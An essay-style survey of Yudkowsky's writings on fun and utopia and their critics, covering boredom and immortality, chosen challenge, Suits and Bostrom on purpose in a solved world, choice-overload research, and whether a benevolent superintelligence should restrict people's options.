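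An agent that has to keep exploring might still not be curious in any sense that people value. *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* argues that to learn things, an agent must sometimes do what curiosity makes humans do, but it needn't care about curiosity for its own sake. A mining company, for example, can pay for prospecting every year because it expects a profit, even if nobody there likes geology. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares, describes curiosity as a set of instincts about what is worth investigating. A strange squawk from the bathroom makes people very curious, but finding their hand still attached to their wrist in the morning does not. A different kind of mind could study past cases where investigation was useful and draw explicit conclusions about when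 to investigate.

Whether curiosity does people any good also depends on what it is directed at. *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* considers a proposal to make an AI as curious as possible, in the hope that it would find humans too interesting to harm. But the most complex and unpredictable thing about people might be how their fingerprints form, while their cooking might follow from a few taste receptors. An extremely curious AI might then grow a trillion fingers in vats and feed everybody sludge.

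Yudkowsky and his critics agree that a goal-seeking agent explores for as long as exploring helps it reach its goals, but they disagree about what happens afterwards. If people want novelty for its own sake, a civilisation that stops exploring at that point has lost something, however efficient it is. Yudkowsky's claim depends on human preferences, so his critics can challenge it more effectively by questioning those preferences than by arguing about efficiency.

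### Whether people want as much novelty as Yudkowsky does

Yudkowsky imagines aliens who are less easily bored than humans. Their whole civilisation might be devoted to playing the most exciting level of the most exciting video game ever discovered, perhaps while nonsentient AIs search for a better one. Other aliens might find enough novelty in pixels of a slightly different shade. Aliens more easily bored than we are might look at one day in one human life and never bother with the rest of us. Their civilisation would seem chaotic to humans, since nobody would play a game long enough to get good at it. Only species with similar kinds of boredom would find each other worth visiting.

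Robin Hanson suggested that humans already differ in this way. He asked whether Yudkowsky was describing "the Eliezer concept of boring, instead of the human concept". He said that many people happily keep winning by the same method year after year, and that it keeps bringing them money, status and sex. When they want novelty, such as a new car every year or a regular promotion, they want it as a sign of status and do not expect to learn anything.

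Yudkowsky asked in reply whether these people eat the same food every day, buy the same things every time they shop, or see the same film every time they go to the cinema. He thought Hanson was viewing their lives from a distance, which made them seem the same, and that up close they were nothing like playing one level of one video game.

This is a good answer to the claim that people are content with repetition, but a weaker one to the claim that they don't care about learning. A different dinner every night may teach the diner nothing, and by Yudkowsky's own test recoloured pixels don't count as novelty. He would need to show that people want the deeper kind of novelty, and the variety in what they buy doesn't show that. Another reader came closer by arguing that much of the fun in video games comes from the brain learning something, although players would not call it learning. Learning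 may also explain the fun of practising free kicks, but it is a less plausible explanation for why somebody buys this year's model of the same car.

Readers also disagreed with each other. One compared people who can play *Mario Kart* thousands of times with people who need each new *Final Fantasy*, and noted that plenty of people never tire of bowling. He asked whether it would be fair for the novelty-lovers to use far more energy on their fun, and suggested giving each group half of the resources so that the bowlers could enjoy theirs for longer. Someone replied that *Mario Kart* lasts partly because people play it with friends, and other people are a very complex source of novelty. This is plausible, and it would mean that many people who seem to love repetition get their novelty from the people they play with.

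If some people would still choose repetition after careful reflection, Yudkowsky has no further argument against them. They could bowl for a century while others learned new sciences, and neither group would necessarily be mistaken. His warning would still apply to a future in which nobody cared about novelty.

### Bernard Williams and the woman who lived too long

Yudkowsky wants people to keep their boredom and live for a very long time. The philosopher Bernard Williams's "The Makropulos Case" (1973) argues that this combination must end badly. Its title comes from a Karel Čapek play about Elina Makropulos, whose father tested an elixir of life on her in the sixteenth century. Now more than three hundred years old, she finds everything joyless, and singing and silence are the same to her. She refuses another dose and dies.

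Williams explains Elina's state by distinguishing two kinds of desire. A conditional desire applies only if the person goes on living. Somebody who would be glad to die tonight may still want painkillers in the meantime. A categorical desire, such as wanting to finish a novel or see a child grow up, gives a person a reason to go on living. Elina has kept the character of a woman of about forty, and everything that could happen to such a woman and make sense to her already has, so she has no categorical desires left. Williams thought that anyone who lived long enough would end up like this.

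Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014), in *Immortality and Boredom*, object that three centuries is a remarkably short time to run out of reasons to live. They agree with the philosopher Connie Rosati that Williams may be right about people with narrow interests and a low tolerance for boredom, but that others seem to find nearly everything interesting. They also think that Williams and his supporters picture life as a library with a large but fixed number of books. New novels, people and problems keep appearing, so there may never be a last book. In his arguments about growing minds, Yudkowsky addressed whether the supply really is unlimited.

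John Martin Fischer had already given a reply in 1994 that does not need an unlimited supply, by distinguishing self-exhausting pleasures from repeatable ones. Running a marathon to prove you can is self-exhausting, because a second marathon would prove nothing more. Good food, music and sex are repeatable, as long as people space them out. Corliss Lamont had made a similar point about water, which he still loved after drinking it for sixty-two years. A reader of "In Praise of Boredom" independently said much the same about strawberries. Eaten every six months, they may not be as good as they were the first time, but they don't obviously keep getting worse.

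Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin describe an endless, comfortable life with good meals and beautiful music every week, great sex once a month, and nothing else. They admit that this life leaves out much of what people value, such as love and achievement, and claim only that it would give somebody a reason to keep living. Yudkowsky could accept that claim and still want more from a Eutopia.

A sharper disagreement concerns what makes something worth repeating. The philosopher Shelly Kagan imagined an immortal museum visitor who has seen billions of great artworks and got everything there is to get out of them. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin reply that this treats art as a source of information. They think that the experience may be valuable in itself, and that it is as odd to say you have got everything there is to get out of art as it would be to say so of friendship. The same criticism applies to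 Yudkowsky's idea that an activity is old when it no longer teaches insights.

His exceptions cover some of these cases. Drinking water is simple and necessary, and a friendship is general enough to allow endless different conversations. But someone might play the same recording of a song every spring on their wedding anniversary. They learn nothing from it, it supports nothing else, and they repeat one specific thing exactly. Yudkowsky's rule seems to count this as boring, and I think the rule is wrong here. It considers what people repeat but not how often, and Fischer's point about spacing would improve it. A civilisation that played the song all day would still have the problem Yudkowsky describes.

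Williams's supporters also worry that immortals would lose their motivation. Todd May argues that choices would lose their seriousness if there were always time to become a novelist later. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin answer that people could reasonably hope only for medical immortality, which protects them from ageing and disease but not from accidents. The researcher Steven Austad estimated that such people would live for 5,775 years on average. At a constant risk of accident, about one in a hundred would live past 26,600 years. Their time would therefore still be limited, although a deadline thousands of years away may not motivate them much.

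Later writers have made more modest claims. Gorman thinks the best version of Williams's argument shows only that no one has good reason to bet on being the kind of person who would enjoy immortality, although such people may be possible. Burley (2009), in *Immortality and Meaning*, thinks neither side has firm grounds. Gorman's conclusion matters most if the bet is irreversible. Someone who can stop taking the elixir, as Elina could, needs only a reason to take the next dose.

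Williams's argument also depends on Elina's character staying the same, whereas the minds Yudkowsky describes would keep growing. But Williams thought that a person needs a stable set of categorical desires to remain the same person, so if Elina changed enough to find new reasons to live, she would no longer be Elina. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin doubt that identity requires this, and ordinary lives support them. A woman of sixty may want almost nothing that she wanted at six, and she still thinks of the six-year-old as herself. Five thousand years of growth would change a person much more, but the change could be just as gradual.

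## Challenge, skill and doing things for oneself

Someone who never ran out of new things, and never lost the taste for them, would still need something to do. In "High Challenge", Yudkowsky follows a familiar prediction to its conclusion. Machines will do all the work, including engineering, while people own the capital and play computer games to avoid boredom. But good games take effort, so somebody will write programs that take over when a player gets stuck. One programmer will then be making the game harder while another makes it easier, and it would be simpler to sell an easy game that hands out gold and experience points faster. Eventually people will just stare forever at a screen that says "YOU WIN", and perhaps build a robot to do that for them too.

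The joke depends on the false idea that people play for the gold. Yudkowsky thinks people make the same mistake about life when they look forward to the end of work. He would rather remove low-quality work to make way for high-quality work. A translator who loves hunting for the right phrase and hates sending invoices gains from a machine that sends the invoices. If the machine also translates, she gets a finished book but loses the part of the job she liked.

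One reader objected that "work" just means whatever you would rather have someone else do, like cleaning the toilet, so people should get rid of all of it. Yudkowsky could accept this, because the translator's hunt for phrases isn't work by that definition. The definition also gives a practical test, whether a person would hand over the task if they could, and the answer will vary from person to person.

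Games are less clear evidence for the value of challenge than Yudkowsky suggests, because not all the pleasure they give depends on difficulty. A wealthy and fit reader, who could have chosen almost any other amusement, had spent just over 1,000 hours in three years on the online fantasy game *World of Warcraft*. He said the attraction was clear goals, visible progress and steady, small rewards, and he compared it to direct stimulation of the brain's pleasure centre. Good play took sophisticated tactics, but he thought they didn't explain the appeal, because poor players enjoyed the game too. Another reader refused to play games of that kind and said a game was only really fun if he failed repeatedly before he got good.

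### Wanting the result and wanting to do it

Yudkowsky distinguishes goals that are good to satisfy from goals that are good to pursue. Suppose you spend twenty years working on a cure for cancer, learning new skills and making friends along the way, and then an alien superintelligence offers to sell you one for thirty dollars. He says you should take it, because the suffering of even one patient outweighs any fun you might have had solving the problem. But curing cancer is a goal that can be completed, and a civilisation that had completed every such goal would need others whose value lies in the activity.

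He frames this as the difference between valuing a 3D state and a 4D state. A 3D state is how the world is at one moment, such as nobody having cancer. A 4D state includes how things unfold over time, such as people spending their lives getting better at the cello.

One reader doubted the distinction because memories are physical, so a snapshot of the world already includes them. Suppose two women on a summit both remember a hard climb, but one climbed and the other arrived by helicopter with false memories. If their brains are in the same state, no snapshot of them could tell them apart. Anyone who thinks the climber has something the other woman lacks must care about what happened as well as what each remembers. Yudkowsky does, because he thinks people can reasonably value things outside their own minds. The reader's objection works only for someone who cares about nothing except present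 states.

Yudkowsky says that a race needs real rivals, a real chance of losing and a runner who relies on their own skill and willpower rather than a button marked "Win". He adds that a contest between designers of robot cars would be purer than a footrace, because nobody designs their own leg muscles. When readers pointed out that nobody designs their own brain either, he answered that he had said "purer", not "pure". If effort can be more or less one's own, a coach or good shoes need not spoil an achievement, and there may be no exact point at which help becomes too much.

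Yudkowsky's case is less persuasive to people who would prefer a passive but blissful existence. Evolution built his mind to solve problems, but he admits that this doesn't justify solving them. His justification is that he doesn't want to become a "happy blob", a preference these people don't share.

### Bodies, tools and consequences

In *Sensual Experience*, Yudkowsky compares running from a tiger with pressing the "W" key while a picture of a tiger chases you. He objects that much less information passes between the player and the game, and that it arrives in the wrong form, not that the computer tiger is unreal. A real runner sees the whole field of vision move, senses the motion through the inner ear, and feels wind on the skin and strain in the muscles, all of which engages far more neurons than a flat screen does.

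Programming has the same defect for Yudkowsky. It can use any amount of talent, and getting a program to work on the dozenth attempt probably feels as good as a random moment on a motorcycle, although he has never ridden one. But there is "no wind on my face", and because his ancestors never wrote programs, he has no brain areas dedicated to the task. One remedy is an environment that suits human bodies better than an office does. The other is to add new senses, new limbs and the brain areas to go with them, which would take an intelligence able to rewrite brains without breaking them. He is cautious about this because vivid sensations, like those of eating potato chips, easily make a task absorbing whether or not it is worth doing.

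Another programmer suggested a different explanation of why some mental work absorbs people. He had spent about as much time on mathematics as on programming, and found programming more engaging because code with a mistake in it fails when you run it. This kind of feedback would also explain why a chess player can sit nearly motionless for five hours without getting bored. Rich sensations probably make many activities better, but quick and accurate feedback may matter as much.

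In "Living By Your Own Strength", as summarised in *[SEQ RERUN] Living By Your Own Strength*, Yudkowsky contrasts hunter-gatherers, who strung their own bows and whittled their own flutes, with modern people, who feel alienated partly because they rely on things they don't understand and couldn't make. He accepts that civilisation currently needs specialists, but thinks a society with power to spare could treat life as a way of acquiring new strengths instead of making people ever more dependent. In *31 Laws of Fun* he tells writers to ask what the inhabitants of a utopia could do for themselves, and says the inhabitants should look more formidable than we do.

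Very long lives would make this more practical. If a household depends on 200 trades, from glassmaking to chip design, and each takes five years to learn, learning them all would take 1,000 years. That is impossible now, but it would be only a tenth of a 10,000-year life. It might not be fun, though.

Psychologists have some evidence that people value things more when they make them. Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely (2012) found that people who had assembled a plain IKEA storage box offered 63% more for it than others offered for an identical ready-made box. In another of their experiments, people who had to stop two steps before the end offered much less than people who finished. These results support the idea that people value what they complete by their own effort. However, the builders followed printed instructions and did not need to understand furniture, so the results don't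 show that people want to know how everything around them works.

Yudkowsky also thinks a life needs consequences. In "Emotional Involvement" he says that some video games have moved him to tears, but less powerfully than significantly helping one real person. Once a game is over, nothing that happened in it matters to the rest of the player's life. Human emotions evolved to respond most strongly to events with large consequences, such as falling in love or finding food when hungry. He concludes that a utopia of one excellent game after another would fail, even if each game were difficult, new and vivid, because it would cut life into disconnected episodes.

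Several readers thought Yudkowsky underestimated games. One recalled that at about twelve he was about to win a race at the hardest level of *F-Zero* when his hovercraft exploded, and he lay on the floor for several minutes, almost catatonic. Another still winced at decisions he had made years earlier in recorded strategy-game matches. A reader of *31 Laws of Fun* complained that Yudkowsky assumed players could not learn from a virtual experience, discuss it, or carry anything over to the next one.

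Their complaint is fair, but it doesn't refute most of Yudkowsky's point. The members of a chess league that had run for three hundred years could have old rivalries, former pupils who now beat them, and a famous blunder they still argued about. Their games would form a life story, whereas a thousand brilliant games played alone, each one forgotten, would not. A life story depends on whether its episodes connect, and they can connect even in a life spent mostly on games.

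### Whether chosen difficulty is a pretence

If machines did everything better than people, would someone who still built a house by hand be meeting a real challenge or acting one out? The philosopher Bernard Suits discussed almost exactly this case in *The Grasshopper* (1978), a dialogue in which Aesop's grasshopper defends a life of play.

Suits defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". His longer definition has four parts, which golf illustrates. The player has a goal that can be described without mentioning the game, such as getting the ball into the hole. The player may pursue it only by permitted means, which in golf means hitting the ball with a club. The rules forbid more efficient means, such as carrying the ball to the hole and dropping it in. The player accepts the rules because they make the activity possible.

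On this account a golfer isn't pretending, because overcoming an unnecessary obstacle can still take real skill. Everyone knows there are easier ways to get a ball into a hole, but the shot is still hard. Similarly, millions of people still play chess decades after Deep Blue's victory.

Suits goes further and argues that game playing is the ideal of existence. He imagines a utopia where people can have any object or piece of knowledge by asking for it. John Striver gets bored there and takes up carpentry, although houses are available on request. William Seeker investigates scientific questions whose answers the computers already hold, much as somebody does a crossword without looking at the solution. Both are playing games, because they have chosen a less efficient method in order to have something to do. Suits concludes that only games would be left in this utopia, since he thinks morality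 would lose its purpose without evils to prevent, and art would lose its subject matter without human hopes and frustrations.

That conclusion is too sweeping. A quiet evening with an old friend is worthwhile without any obstacles, and so is listening to a string quartet. The philosopher Christopher Yorke, who wrote his doctoral thesis on Suits's utopia, makes a different criticism. Suits never describes the games that would keep his utopians going, and mainly says we should start inventing them. Yorke argues that without a convincing account of such games, Suits has assumed what he needed to prove, that some set of games could sustain a meaningful life. An endless supply of games would not answer him, because each might still be too trivial to live for.

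A reader of "High Challenge" who gave up online games found another weakness in games. An extraordinarily efficient method that would be an invention in the real world is cheating in a game, and the developers will remove it. This follows from Suits's definition, because the rules of a game exist to forbid efficient methods. Someone who most enjoys finding tricks that nobody else has thought of will find many games stifling. Contests with few rules, such as designing the fastest possible car, help a little, but even there the inventor must not use the machine that could design a faster one.

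Yudkowsky doubts that people can just choose to do without the machine, because he thinks that offering a way round a challenge makes it feel less real, even to people who diligently refuse it (*31 Laws of Fun*). Mountaineers seem able to enjoy a peak with a railway to the top, so the effect can't be universal. It is probably stronger when somebody needs the result. A doctor who diagnosed patients herself for pleasure when a better machine was available would be putting her fun ahead of their health.

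Suits was also uneasy. Near the end of the book, the Grasshopper has a vision in which people come to think that a life of mere games is hardly worth living. They persuade themselves that handmade houses are better than the ones computers supply and that solved problems need solving again, and they turn against the machines. Their utopia ends when they forget that carpentry was ever a game.

### Bostrom's solved world

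In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would give people a purpose in a world where technology had solved every practical problem. He distinguishes shallow redundancy, in which machines take over people's jobs, from deep redundancy, in which most of what people do outside their jobs also loses its practical point. A retired person today might shop, exercise and study. In Bostrom's world, a machine would predict your taste in clothes better than you could, a drug would make you fit, and a change to your brain would teach you French. The prediction in Yudkowsky's "High Challenge" is only that people would have nothing to do except play. In Bostrom's world, they would also have no practical reason to practise, because they could gain any skill without it.

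His answer has five layers. People could feel a great deal of pleasure. Their experiences could have a rich texture, as when someone takes in a beautiful landscape with full attention and understanding. They could pursue activities as ends in themselves. They could adopt artificial purposes, which are goals chosen to give them something to strive for, as in Suits's games. And they could keep purposes that come from their ties to other people and traditions.

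Artificial purposes can give people a real reason to do things themselves. If your goal is to reach a summit on your own legs, a machine can't achieve it for you by carrying you there. However, you can drop the goal whenever it becomes unpleasant. Bostrom considers using technology to strengthen people's motivation, but that comes close to what Peer's software did when it set him carving table legs. A goal that someone adopts because they already love mountains seems much better than one installed by a device, though both would keep them climbing.

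Social purposes address the worry about pretence more directly. A woman may want her father to speak at her wedding. A machine could write and deliver a funnier speech, but she wants his. He has a real reason to do it himself, and nobody invented the task to keep him busy. Purposes like this could survive any advance in technology, as long as people still care who does things. They may also be too few to fill a very long life, and people without close ties would have fewer of them.

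Critics can also deny that a solved world will ever arrive. Rivals may keep changing the problems, as they do for companies and predators, so some effort would remain useful. But this gives people a purpose only if their own effort helps. If machines also handle the rivalry better, people will be as redundant as they would be in a solved world. The case for chosen difficulty therefore can't depend on anyone needing the results.

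### One reader's objections

Alicorn's *Local Ordinances of Fun* (2012) lists which of Yudkowsky's laws she would hate to live under. She wrote the LessWrong post to warn against any general laws of fun, and did not offer a better list.

She thought the law about making your own tools was incomplete because it left out what people can do for each other. Hunter-gatherers also ate food that others had gathered and listened to music that others played. She might want to play the flute now, even if whittling one was on her schedule for "century seventeen". In the comments she said she was happy for other people to live by their own strength but objected to enforcing it. She did not want to eat bugs in a fake savannah for fifty years while she worked out how to fire pots for cooking.

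One reader joked that she would have to complete a singing quest to get access to flutes. Another reader took this seriously and pointed out that the best flute players might be poor singers. Will Sawin answered that a musician could start with a flute and earn everything else by playing it, since the rules "can be adapted to individuals without being chosen by individuals". This would solve the flute problem, but someone other than the musician would still set the challenges.

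The idea of an AI deliberately withholding help bothered Alicorn most. She plans to try making her own butter one day, but is glad she doesn't have to do it to have scrambled eggs. If an AI could get her out of a difficulty but made her struggle through it, she would resent it as she had resented busywork at school. Unless the AI deceived people about their situation, anyone who went without something would know that somebody had decided they should. She could accept a scary Eutopia more easily than a disappointing one.

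Vladimir Nesov replied that she had misread the essays' purpose. He said they train people to notice what is wrong with proposed utopias and are "emphatically NOT" rules for an AI to enforce. Yudkowsky's description of the laws as advice to authors and futurists supports him. Robert Miles made a similar correction to her complaint about the savannah. Yudkowsky had said only that a good world would be more like the savannah than a windowless office is. She answered that offices at least have air conditioning.

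These corrections answer the charge that Yudkowsky wanted to impose his tastes on everyone, but they don't show that his tastes are typical. Alicorn responded to the law about pleasant surprises with a written scream. She once stopped watching a television programme halfway through and left the room to look up what happened next, because her best friend wouldn't tell her. Another commenter called her an anomaly. AdeleneDawner replied that it isn't rare to be anomalous in some way, and that any of the laws might horrify somebody.

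A rough calculation supports her. If each of the 31 laws suits 95% of people, and disliking one law is unrelated to disliking another, only about 20% of people would be content with all of them. Even at 99% per law, more than a quarter would object to at least one. Real tastes cluster, so the true share of objectors would be smaller, and a few of the laws describe problems rather than preferences. Still, a list that long can fully suit only a few people even if each law suits nearly everyone.

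The people who discussed the laws were also a narrow sample: readers of a blog about reasoning, many of whom wrote software or played demanding games. One commenter, taw, pointed out that no literary utopia has people watching kitten videos, although people with the whole internet to choose from spend many hours doing so. This suggests that Yudkowsky's formidable citizens, who are always growing stronger, partly reflect the tastes of ambitious people, and that plenty of others would want more time to relax, even if they wouldn't want only that.

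Perhaps the most useful comment came from TheOtherDave, who separated the value of challenge in general from the value of a particular challenge. Nearly everyone in the discussion agreed that a life without challenge would be worse, but nobody would preserve cancer because it is a challenge. He thought that keeping people ignorant so that they could enjoy finding things out made as little sense as keeping them ill so that they could appreciate health. On this view, almost everyone may be better off with some challenge, but each particular challenge still has to be justified separately, and the people who have to face it are usually the best judges of whether it is.

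## Choice, stable rules and life beside stronger minds

If people are usually the best judges of which challenges they should face, it is hard to know how a much cleverer helper should treat them. It could arrange for every life to go well, but then people would have little left to decide. Yudkowsky discusses this problem in *Free to Optimize*, starting from stare decisis, the legal principle that courts should follow earlier decisions.

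He had assumed the principle expressed respect for the past, which seemed to him as silly as making engineers copy older engineers. Then he learned the usual rationale, that people can sign contracts and make plans only if they can predict what a court will do. On this view, a judge's job is to provide a predictable setting in which people can improve their own lives, even if some rulings are worse as a result.

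Yudkowsky thinks very strong help can go wrong in two ways. It can cut the link between what people choose and what happens to them, and people can come to rely on it so completely that they stop trying, like some heirs to enormous trust funds. Hiding the help might cure the complacency, but he rejects this because people want to steer their own lives, not just to believe that they do.

### An AI that tops up your earnings

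Suppose an AI's goal is for you to end up with at least $1,000,000. It predicts that you will earn $999,750, so it gives you $250. You seem to have earned 99.975% of the money yourself, but if you had done nothing all year, the AI would have given you the whole million. A second AI gives you a million dollars at the start, whatever you do. Yudkowsky suggests that the second AI has interfered less, even though it gave you 4,000 times as much. Other levels of earnings, which are not in the essay, show the difference more clearly.

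| You earn | Total with the top-up | Total with the flat grant |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |
| $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 | $2,200,000 |

With the top-up, nothing you earn below a million makes any difference to your total. With the flat grant, every dollar counts.

Yudkowsky has an imaginary sceptic complain that the value of help now depends on the AI's private reasoning. An AI that gave you a million dollars because it had calculated that you would end up with exactly $1,999,750 would be steering you again, even though its action would look the same. A reader suggested a simpler test: ask what the AI would have done if you had worked harder or less hard. This seems to capture most of what worried Yudkowsky, and it resembles how economists assess welfare payments by calculating how much of a benefit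 people lose for each extra pound they earn.

### What good rules could prevent

Yudkowsky proposes helping people by giving them a world with better rules, which would be stable, the same for everyone and simple enough to understand. He says people pray to anything that resembles a god, but they learn how gravity works and use it instead of asking it to ignore their aeroplane. Once the rules had been chosen well, no power would adjust individual lives. He does not claim that this is the best possible form of help, only that any alternative ought to be at least as good.

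Rules like these could prevent many harms that have a simple physical description. Suppose a damaged spinal cord always regrew within a month. Careless drivers would still injure people, but nobody would lose the use of their legs for life, and everybody could plan around the rule. Like the flat grant, a rule could also guarantee food and shelter without anyone monitoring how the recipients lived.

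Other harms are much harder to prevent this way. A man might spend years persuading his wife that her friends despise her, using only ordinary conversation. Any simple rule that stopped him would also stop people from giving honest warnings about bad friends. To tell the difference, a power would have to understand each marriage, and it would then be judging individual lives again.

Rules about people also tend to become complicated. One reader thought a good tax code would take about a page. Another replied that a single popular American tax credit takes several pages, and that the law must also define income and decide how to treat corporations. Yudkowsky thinks modern legal systems fail his test because nobody can know all the rules. He proposed a constitutional requirement that one person be able to read the whole law in a month while sleeping eight hours a night. At 250 words a minute,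 that allows about seven million words. The US tax code alone, which the National Taxpayer Advocate counted at nearly four million words in 2012, would use more than half of that.

Another reader feared that improved laws of nature would be so complex that only an intelligence could run them, so people would in effect live under an alien mind. He suggested that perhaps the system should seem like a person, since humans are good at predicting people. Yudkowsky agreed that judges are easier to predict than the equations of electromagnetism, even though judges are far more complicated, because people can imagine reasoning as a judge does. But he noted that this would work less well with a mind much smarter than their own.

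The AI might also foresee how every life would turn out under each possible set of rules. Even then, choosing the rules probably wouldn't settle everyone's fate, because choosing among a thousand sets is like making ten yes-or-no decisions, which can't arrange billions of lives in detail. The choice would shape the general character of the future and leave most of the rest to its inhabitants.

Some theologians similarly argue that God allows earthquakes and disease because people need regular laws of nature to plan their lives and learn from their actions. But those laws could be regular and still let damaged spinal cords regrow.

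### Options that hurt people who refuse them

In *Harmful Options*, Yudkowsky argues that extra choices can make people worse off. An ideally rational agent could ignore an option it knew to be worse, but real agents have to spend time and effort evaluating their options. He points out that a one-line chess program would be invincible if its only legal move were the winning one.

His explanation of why choice hurts relies on people feeling a loss about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as an equal gain. A diner who chooses one dessert from a menu of two gives up one, but a diner with a menu of fourteen gives up thirteen. If every dessert is worth 1 and every rejected dessert counts as a loss of 2, the short menu leaves the diner at −1 and the long one at −25. Taken literally, then, the explanation implies that both diners would be better off without a menu. People clearly don't count every rejected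 dessert in full, and the longer menu is also more likely to include something they love.

The best-known evidence comes from Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper (2000), who set up a tasting table in a Californian grocery shop and alternated between 6 and 24 jams. The larger display attracted 60% of passing customers and the smaller one 40%. But 30% of those who stopped at the smaller display bought a jar, compared with 3% at the larger one. In another experiment, people who chose a chocolate from 6 enjoyed it more than people who chose from 30.

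Later research has not supported a general effect of this kind. Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd (2010) combined 50 published and unpublished experiments, with 5,036 participants. The average effect was close to zero (0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12), but the results varied a lot between experiments. Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman (2015) analysed 99 results from 7,202 participants to find out why. They concluded that large selections do harm in certain conditions, such as when the options are hard to compare or people don't know what they want. In *A Better Test of Choice Overload*, Mark Dean, Dilip Ravindran and Jörg Stoye (2022) argued that the usual tests are too weak to detect the problem, and found strong evidence of it with a more powerful test.

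So more choice may make people unhappy under conditions that would be common in the future Yudkowsky imagines, though it does not generally do so. Someone choosing between a century of mathematics and a new set of senses, for example, would have experienced neither and would find them very hard to compare.

This leaves open which choices to eliminate to make people happier, a question that a writer at Econlib (2004) put to Barry Schwartz, the psychologist who made the problem famous. A jam that adds to one shopper's confusion may be another's favourite. People can also limit their own choices, as one of Yudkowsky's readers does by never opening a restaurant menu and copying the order of someone else at the table.

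Yudkowsky also worries that an easy way round a challenge can spoil it. This is a better argument because it does not depend on the number of options. He imagines a difficult computer game in which the player can always see a corridor leading straight to all the rewards. Someone later reported this problem in *Deus Ex: Human Revolution*, where ventilation shafts get round almost every obstacle. Yudkowsky also imagines a Devil who makes a man's life miserable only by offering him wishes, which the man always refuses.

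An experiment by Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert (2002) provides some support. Photography students made two prints and had to give one away. Those who could change their minds over the next few days liked the print they kept less than did those whose decision was final. People did not predict this, and many preferred to have the chance to swap. The study was small and the stakes were low, but it shows how an option can make people like what they have less, even if they never use it.

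Yudkowsky's claim that refusing a cookie leaves people with less mental energy has weaker support. The idea comes from an experiment by Roy Baumeister and colleagues (1998), in which people who had to eat radishes instead of chocolate gave up on an impossible puzzle after about 8 minutes, compared with 19 for those allowed the chocolate. Martin Hagger and colleagues (2016) tested the general idea on 2,141 participants in 23 laboratories, using a computer task instead of food, and found an effect of only 0.04 standard deviations.

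### Temptations that never stop

John C. Wright's *The Golden Age* trilogy is set in a society whose superintelligent AIs, the Sophotechs, will do almost anything an adult asks, including rewriting his brain. When the hero, Phaethon, comes of age, his father Helion warns him that the law forbids no peaceful activity, and that society will let him destroy himself. In *Devil's Offers*, Yudkowsky calls this a dangerous and inhospitable place to live, because people would have to resist overwhelming temptation throughout their lives.

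Long lives make the danger worse. To have a 90% chance of never giving way in a century, someone would need an average daily risk below about 1 in 350,000. Over 10,000 years, the daily risk would have to be below 1 in 35 million.

A reader pointed out that Wright's characters can protect themselves by signing a "Werewolf Contract", which appoints someone to keep them away from addictions, by force if necessary. Robin Hanson agreed that a single decision to accept protection could guard against all later moments of weakness. But self-protection has risks. Another reader recalled Wright's Orpheus, an immensely rich man who has permanently fixed his own values and is now hopelessly out of touch.

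Yudkowsky objects mainly that the Sophotechs offer people powers they could not have acquired themselves. He would rather make people study neuroscience until they could edit their own brains. The more dangerous the power, the more of the work they would have to do. For the most dangerous powers, they would also have to make the scientific discoveries themselves, and the ruling AI might prohibit standard textbooks. He hopes that anyone smart enough to do the damage unaided would also be smart enough not to. *31 Laws of Fun* states the rule as "dangerous options need correspondingly difficult locks".

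Hanson replied that being able to recreate a power from scratch is not a strong sign that someone will use it well. Someone else noted that learning to change a brain is easier than learning to repair one that has gone wrong. Yudkowsky's locks favor talent and persistence, so a brilliant neuroscientist in despair would open them before a sensible person who was bad at biology.

But the locks would also impose a delay, and there is good evidence that even small obstacles save lives. In 1998 Britain limited the number of paracetamol tablets that shops could sell in one pack. Keith Hawton and colleagues (2013) estimated that deaths from paracetamol poisoning in England and Wales over the next eleven years were 43% lower than they would otherwise have been, although anyone could still visit a second shop. If much of the benefit comes from delay, a waiting period might protect people almost as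 well as a ban on textbooks, while restricting them much less.

One of Yudkowsky's readers suggested another kind of lock, modelled on Windows XP, which restored the old screen resolution after a few seconds in case the user could no longer see the screen. A change to someone's brain could similarly expire after a day, even if it had removed all desire to go back. To keep the change, they would have to ask for it again in their original state.

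### Who should decide

A liberal would object that this treats adults like children. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to coerce him. Hanson raised a similar concern about *Harmful Options*, asking whom you trust to remove your choices and whether they may do it even if you don't trust them.

Yudkowsky answered that the problem would be easy if people could always be trusted to say when they could be trusted. Since they can't, their own opinion can't settle the matter. He also said that adults are very rarely justified in removing the choices of other adults who haven't chosen to trust them, because human officials are as foolish as everyone else and power corrupts them. A superintelligence that cared about people would not have those faults, and might know far better than they did which decisions they would get wrong. He compared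 people who want to keep every choice with a man who is afraid of flying and drives across the country because he feels safer with his hands on the wheel, although flying is statistically safer.

Yudkowsky once took the liberal side himself and told people that a superintelligence would surely respect their decisions. He now thinks he believed this because he was afraid of having to defend the alternative.

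He also separates withholding a power from forbidding it. Nobody considers gravity tyrannical because they weren't given a trip into space, and they are free to study and build a spaceship. This is a good defence of an AI that declines to hand out dangerous powers, but it does not cover a ban on textbooks, which would stop one person from teaching another. Yudkowsky admits that forbidding people to pass on dangerous powers lies somewhere between withholding a power and taking away one they already have.

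Hanson thought the essay reinforced the impression that Yudkowsky wanted "a God to rule us all". Yudkowsky said he discussed particular cases partly to dispel that impression. His defence of paternalism applies only if the AI is benevolent and wise. The people who would have to check this before switching it on have the same flawed judgement that he wants to protect them from. No existing government or company could use the argument, since each consists of the fallible people he tells us to distrust.

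### The Culture and its Minds

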